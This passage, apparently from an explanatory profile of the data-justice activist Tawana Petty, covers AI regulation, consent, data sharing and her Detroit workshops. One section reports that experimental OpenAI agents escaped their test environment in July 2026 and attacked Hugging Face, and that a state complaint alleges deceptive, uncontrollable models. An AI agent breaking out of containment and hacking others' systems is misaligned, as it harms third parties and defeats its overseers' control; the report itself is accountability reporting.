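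Nair is right about the personal replies, because Petty had criticized men in the tech industry in general and neither guest needed to defend his own record. Nair's airtime figures are weaker evidence than she thought, since 20 minutes between two men is ten each, but the transcript still supports her, because each man clearly has more words in it than Petty. Nair was less fair to Tegmark, whom she accused of never answering the question about distraction. He answered it with the comparison to cancer and strokes, and Nair could have attacked that argument directly.

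### Turning principles into law

Petty was more specific about what governments should do in *Creating a Culture of Consent for Our Digital Future* (2024), an interview that March with Ever Bussey of the Social Science Research Council. Her starting point was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. It has five principles:

- Systems should be safe and should work.
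- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects decisions about them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can fix a problem.

No company or agency had to follow the Blueprint. Petty wanted federal agencies to adopt its principles as policy and legislators to turn them into local, state and federal law. She was tired of task forces and said policymakers should act on "the millions of recommendations" they already had.

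She also wanted to end exemptions for the police. The Blueprint accepts that police may sometimes have to withhold notice of a system to protect their sources and methods. That is reasonable during an investigation, because notice could warn the suspect. After an arrest, that reason is much weaker and notice matters a great deal, because a person can't contest a facial recognition match without knowing it happened.

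While legislators delayed, Petty looked to agencies that could use existing law, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. She told Bussey that she had never expected to be someone "touting regulation and enforcement" and that she still did not trust government blindly. As an example, she cited the FTC's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC, acting under existing law, barred the company from using the technology for security for five years.

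Much of the federal program Petty relied on is now gone. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked two of President Biden's executive orders that she had cited, one on racial equity and one on AI. The Blueprint was never legally binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which she had praised for its account of different kinds of bias, outlasted the orders, but it is voluntary. In July 2025 the White House told the institute to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

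Enforcement of existing law has weakened too. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that harm one group more than another and don't require proof of intent. Algorithms often discriminate this way. The health care algorithm, for example, disadvantaged Black patients even though nobody had designed it to.

Petty had also hoped that money from the Digital Equity Act would pay local groups to teach people how to secure their data and take part in politics. Trump ended that program in May 2025.

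Some members of Congress are still trying to pass binding rules. In December 2025, TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025) reported that Senator Ed Markey and three House members, all Democrats, had reintroduced a bill against algorithmic bias in areas such as lending and hiring. Petty had told Bussey that there is "no blue, red AI harm" and that a law would need support from both parties.

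### "Hallucinations" and responsibility

Petty told Bussey that the words people use for a system's mistakes can protect the companies that make AI. When a chatbot states something false, engineers call it a "hallucination," as if the system had a mind of its own. She thought companies were marketing ChatGPT as an autonomous system that happens to make mistakes, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. In her view, policymakers should reject the idea of "some rogue technology out here lying to everybody" without any human contribution. People chose the training data and decided to release the product.

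At least one company had already tried a defense like the one Petty feared. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The case supports Petty's suspicion that companies may try to blame their AI systems, but it also suggests that courts may not accept this defense.

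A harder test came in July 2026, when hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was evaluating the agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and nobody at the company had told them to attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

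"Rogue" seems a fair word for agents that break out of a test and hack another company. Tegmark went further that July in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, describing such agents as "an alien type of being" that can have goals of its own. This is close to the language Petty distrusts, but a person can believe that a machine acted on its own and still hold its maker responsible. Tegmark didn't use this description to excuse OpenAI. He wanted the government to stop AI companies from releasing products until they met safety standards, as it does with food and medicine.

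California's lawyers agree with Petty about the language. They dismiss talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and say the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

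But the state's case also depends on the models being hard to control. Its lawyers allege that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and could be deceptive and destructive, but deliberately left out safeguards during testing. They also say OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. The less a company can predict what its system will do, the stronger the argument that it should have contained the system better, just as a dog's owner is more to blame for a bite if the dog has bitten people before. Petty is therefore right about responsibility but too quick to dismiss talk of autonomy as an excuse.

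These are still allegations, and OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. A coalition of 15 states has made a similar demand for accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The incident also weakens the distinction Petty drew in 2023 between present harms and "futuristic" ones. By Tegmark's own account, the attack did not do enormous damage, and it was very far from extinction. But AI systems had escaped their developers' control and broken into other people's computers, a small version of what he and Bengio had warned about. In its complaint, California treats this as a present danger to the public and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control."

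## Art, consent and community safety since 2023

Nearly three weeks after her exchange with Bengio and Tegmark, Petty won a fellowship from Just Tech, a program of the nonprofit Social Science Research Council. The fellowship let her spend more time on poetry and on Detroit. Just Tech (2023) picked seven fellows from more than 300 applicants and gave them two years of unrestricted funding.

For her project "Embodying True Safety," Petty planned a theatrical performance, teaching tools and workshops that would use poetry and residents' stories to question the idea that surveillance makes people safe. She had begun working on this theme in her 2020 Stanford project, "Legitimizing True Safety." Stanford PACS described that project's aim as separating safety from security in public debate.

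Parts of the plan went ahead. Petty Propolis, the arts organization she directs, announced a poetry contest on surveillance and safety that accepted "human written submissions only." It offered five winners $250 each and a place in a monthlong exhibition, probably the one at Haverford College in Pennsylvania that ran from March 22 to April 26, 2024. Haverford College's *Observed* (2024) lists work by Petty, four other artists and "poets from around the world," in forms that included spoken word, collage and projection. Petty also moderated a discussion there about keeping a community safe without mass surveillance. The speakers included Hamid Khan, who organizes against police spying in Los Angeles, and Nancy Parker, the director of the Detroit Justice Center.

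The theatrical performance is harder to trace. Petty was billed as Honeycomb in an evening of four one-woman shows in Detroit on May 10, 2024, with poetry, music and storytelling. But Petty Propolis has announced no production called "Embodying True Safety." She may have performed some of the material under other titles, and the fellowship's terms allowed her to change her plans.

### Two workshops

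Petty described her workshop "Deconflating Surveillance with Safety" in *Mycelium Is Technology Is Power Is Poetry*, a 2025 conversation with Rua M. Williams, who researches technology and disability at Purdue University, and the curator Taraneh Fazeli. She asks participants to remember when they felt most whole or joyful. They almost always describe being with friends and family, and not worrying about food, water or rent. She then compares those memories with a camera network like Project Green Light. Participants usually decide that surveillance belongs with security, meaning protection against threats, and that safety is something else.

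Petty says children tend to see this fastest. Elementary school students have asked her how anyone could be safe locked in a house with cameras, without knowing who the neighbors are.

Her opening question partly determines the answer, though. Someone thinking about joy will remember a family dinner, not the lock on the front door, even if the lock helped everyone relax. If Petty asked people when they were last afraid and what would have helped, more of them might mention a camera.

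Her other workshop, "The Poetics of Making Public Comment," teaches a skill she learned in poetry slams, where poets compete under a time limit. Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners may promise speakers two minutes each, she said, then cut them to thirty seconds when a crowd turns up. At a normal speaking pace, that cuts a comment from about 300 words to 75. A speaker who reads a two-minute comment from the beginning will run out of time before reaching a demand at the end.

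Petty teaches people to cut their statements in advance, as a slam poet cuts a poem, so they arrive with versions of different lengths. According to Petty Propolis' *Workshops*, participants choose an issue, turn it into a demand they can make in written or spoken comment, and practice their delivery. For example, a speaker who opposes license plate readers might keep only the vote she wants from the board and the story of a neighbor who lost her car for three weeks, and send the rest in writing.

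This is useful only when officials let people speak. The same board approved its 2019 facial recognition policy before hearing from the public, so better editing would not have helped. Petty Propolis has published no evaluation of either workshop. The public comment workshop would be fairly easy to test by counting how many participants later speak at a meeting and state their demand before their time runs out.

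### Consent and shared data

In her interview with Bussey, Petty called herself "more of a culture shifter" than a teacher of online security. She said that many people have given up on privacy because companies and governments "have our stuff anyway," and she wants them to expect a choice.

Petty's model is consentful technology, whose users knowingly agree to the use of their data and can withdraw that agreement. Una Lee, a designer, and Dann Toliver set out the idea in the zine *Building Consentful Tech*, which adapts a sex-education definition of consent as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Under this definition, clicking "I agree" on a long privacy policy rarely counts as consent, because the user hasn't read the policy, can't change it and may need the service.

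Lee's organization, the Consentful Tech Project, taught these ideas to Detroit's Digital Stewards, residents who build and maintain neighborhood internet networks. It then worked with the Detroit Community Technology Project to turn the training into online lessons. Lee and Petty (2021) followed with a full curriculum in *From Protecting Ourselves to Taking Care of Each Other*. The title describes a change from guarding one's own data to looking after other people's as well. For example, someone who uploads her contacts to an app also shares her friends' numbers. Their own privacy settings can't prevent this, so they depend on her to ask first.

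Withdrawing consent is the hardest part of the definition to put into practice. Suppose a woman at a homeless shelter signs a form that lets it share her record with a food pantry. The two organizations match her files by name and date of birth. Months later she moves out and asks the shelter to delete everything it has on her.

The shelter can delete its own file, but the pantry has a copy, and the county office that linked the two systems and any researcher who received an extract may have copies too. Finding them all requires a log of where the data went, which the shelter may never have kept. The pantry may also have drawn its own conclusions from her record, such as marking her as a heavy user of services, and that label can remain after the data is deleted. If staff turned her away in March because of the label, deleting it in June won't undo the refusal.

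Tamika Lewis, who worked with Petty on Our Data Bodies, described a North Carolina case in Built In's *Racial Equity in Data Integration*. Homeless shelters and food pantries had linked their systems, and people who used several services were targeted as supposed abusers of the system.

Petty told Bussey that real consent takes a commitment to "revocability and reversibility." Revocability is much easier to achieve. The shelter could stop sending the woman's new records to the pantry tomorrow, even if nobody can undo what happened to the old ones.

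She blamed the resistance on data being "worth lots of money" to those who hold it. That explains an advertising company's resistance better than a homeless shelter's, since a shelter may have to keep records to prove to auditors that it spent its grants properly. Deletion can also hide discrimination. If the people an agency has treated worst are the first to withdraw their data, the remaining records will make the agency look fairer than it is.

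### What agencies should do before they share

The decision to link two systems therefore matters more than any later right to leave. Actionable Intelligence for Social Policy (AISP), a University of Pennsylvania center that helps governments combine their data, published a guide to that decision in 2020 and a second edition in 2025. Petty was in the working groups for both.

In AISP's *A Toolkit for Centering Racial Equity Throughout Data Integration* (2025), agencies are told to begin by checking that sharing is legal and ethical and that it has a purpose "that can be linked to action." They should weigh the risks against the benefits, and earn public acceptance as well as legal permission. They should then consider racial equity at six stages:

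- planning
- data collection
- access to data
- analysis
- the use of algorithms and artificial intelligence
- reporting

AISP wants agencies to share power at every stage with the people whose records they hold, and it considers admitting past harm only a first step. It also warns that agencies often look for more data when they could act on what they already know, which is similar to Petty's complaint about task forces.

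In the shelter example, staff would have to say which decision the link was meant to improve. Residents might point out that the pantry only needs to know whether someone qualifies for food. The pantry would then never receive the rest of the woman's file, so nobody would have to get it back.

The second edition came out in February 2025, weeks after President Trump returned to office and began ending federal equity programs. AISP kept its language about race. It removed several contributors' names to protect them but left Petty's in.

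AISP reports that hundreds of organizations and agencies have used the toolkit since 2020, and CTData's *Centering Racial Equity Throughout Data Work* describes a training session on the new edition in Connecticut. Both are signs of interest among people who work with data, but agencies can ignore the advice without penalty, and the number of users is little evidence that any of them now treats people more fairly.

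### Petty Propolis and its fellows

Petty, a poet also called Honeycomb, runs Propolis, an organization named after the resin bees use to seal their hives. She told the Art Matters Foundation that she founded it partly for Black artists who needed a rest "in order to create from a space of healing." Since 2018 it has held festivals and retreats in Idlewild, Michigan, a historic Black resort. It also takes part in water campaigns. In October 2024 it released a poem by Petty about a day she spent delivering water to families with Monica Lewis-Patrick, who leads We the People of Detroit.

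Petty began to fund other people's projects in December 2024, when Petty Propolis opened its Visionary Resistance Fellowships to residents of Detroit and Highland Park, a small city surrounded by Detroit. According to the organization's *Visionary Resistance Fellowships*, five artists received $5,000 each for work on data justice or environmental justice, and seven others received $500. Some of the money came from Petty's Just Tech fellowship.

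One fellow, Alex Hill, proposed mapping Detroit neighborhoods with their residents, who would mark the places they valued. The maps would have fuzzy boundaries, which suit neighborhoods because people often disagree about where one ends. The maps could also supply information that Detroiters had found missing from the city's demolition data.

For his project, "You Should Ride the Bus," Nathaniel Mullen planned to collect riders' stories and use them to produce better signs, maps and links to arrival times, along with a step-by-step zine for people who had never used the system. Clear signs can help people who have been put off by not knowing where to stand or how to pay, though they can't reduce delays.

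Petty Propolis has published descriptions of the fellows' goals but no evaluation of what they achieved. Its fellowship page names only the 2025 group. The organization also announced a Mobile Artist Incubator for spring 2025, in which artists from Detroit and Chicago would travel together by train and bus and produce an anthology. It described the incubator as a multiyear project.

### What counts as technology

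Petty defines technology broadly, as the tools and means of communication that people need in daily life. This helps explain how a data justice program could fund a mud-and-straw building, which another fellow proposed. Petty told Fazeli that her cane was a technology when she shattered her ankle, and that the hand-cranked windows in her car are too. She also included mycelium, the underground threads through which fungi spread, as a model for how small local projects can connect.

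She explains this to policymakers, who she thinks have focused almost entirely on AI since the current excitement began. One objection is that a word covering canes and fungi is too vague to be useful in policy, and a law on facial recognition does need a narrower term.

In the same conversation, Williams gave a practical reason for the broad meaning. Disabled people whom Williams interviewed often doubted that they used assistive technology, though they relied on things like blackout curtains. Institutions recognize only certain devices, which affects what they will provide. Similarly, if city officials looking for technology to make a street safer think only of digital products, they will compare camera systems and never consider a bench.

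Petty also doubts attempts to replicate human intelligence. She said that people "haven't fully defined what intelligence is for humans," and that she had no interest in a digital replica of a society that is already struggling. The lack of a definition is not much of an obstacle to engineers, who can build a system that does a task well without agreeing on what intelligence is. Her other objection is about whether such a replica would be worth having, since it could inherit that society's prejudices.

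### Present work

In 2023, Petty received awards from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Detroit People's Platform, a local activist group. Business Insider put her on its AI Power List in 2024.

Her two-year Just Tech fellowship ended in 2025. She continues to run Petty Propolis, which still advertised both workshops in 2026, along with one on writing poetry and another based on her anti-racism curriculum. She has been on the steering committee of Computer Science for Detroit, a local education initiative, since at least spring 2024. Socialism 2026, a left-wing political conference, listed her as a speaker and identified her as executive director of Petty Propolis.
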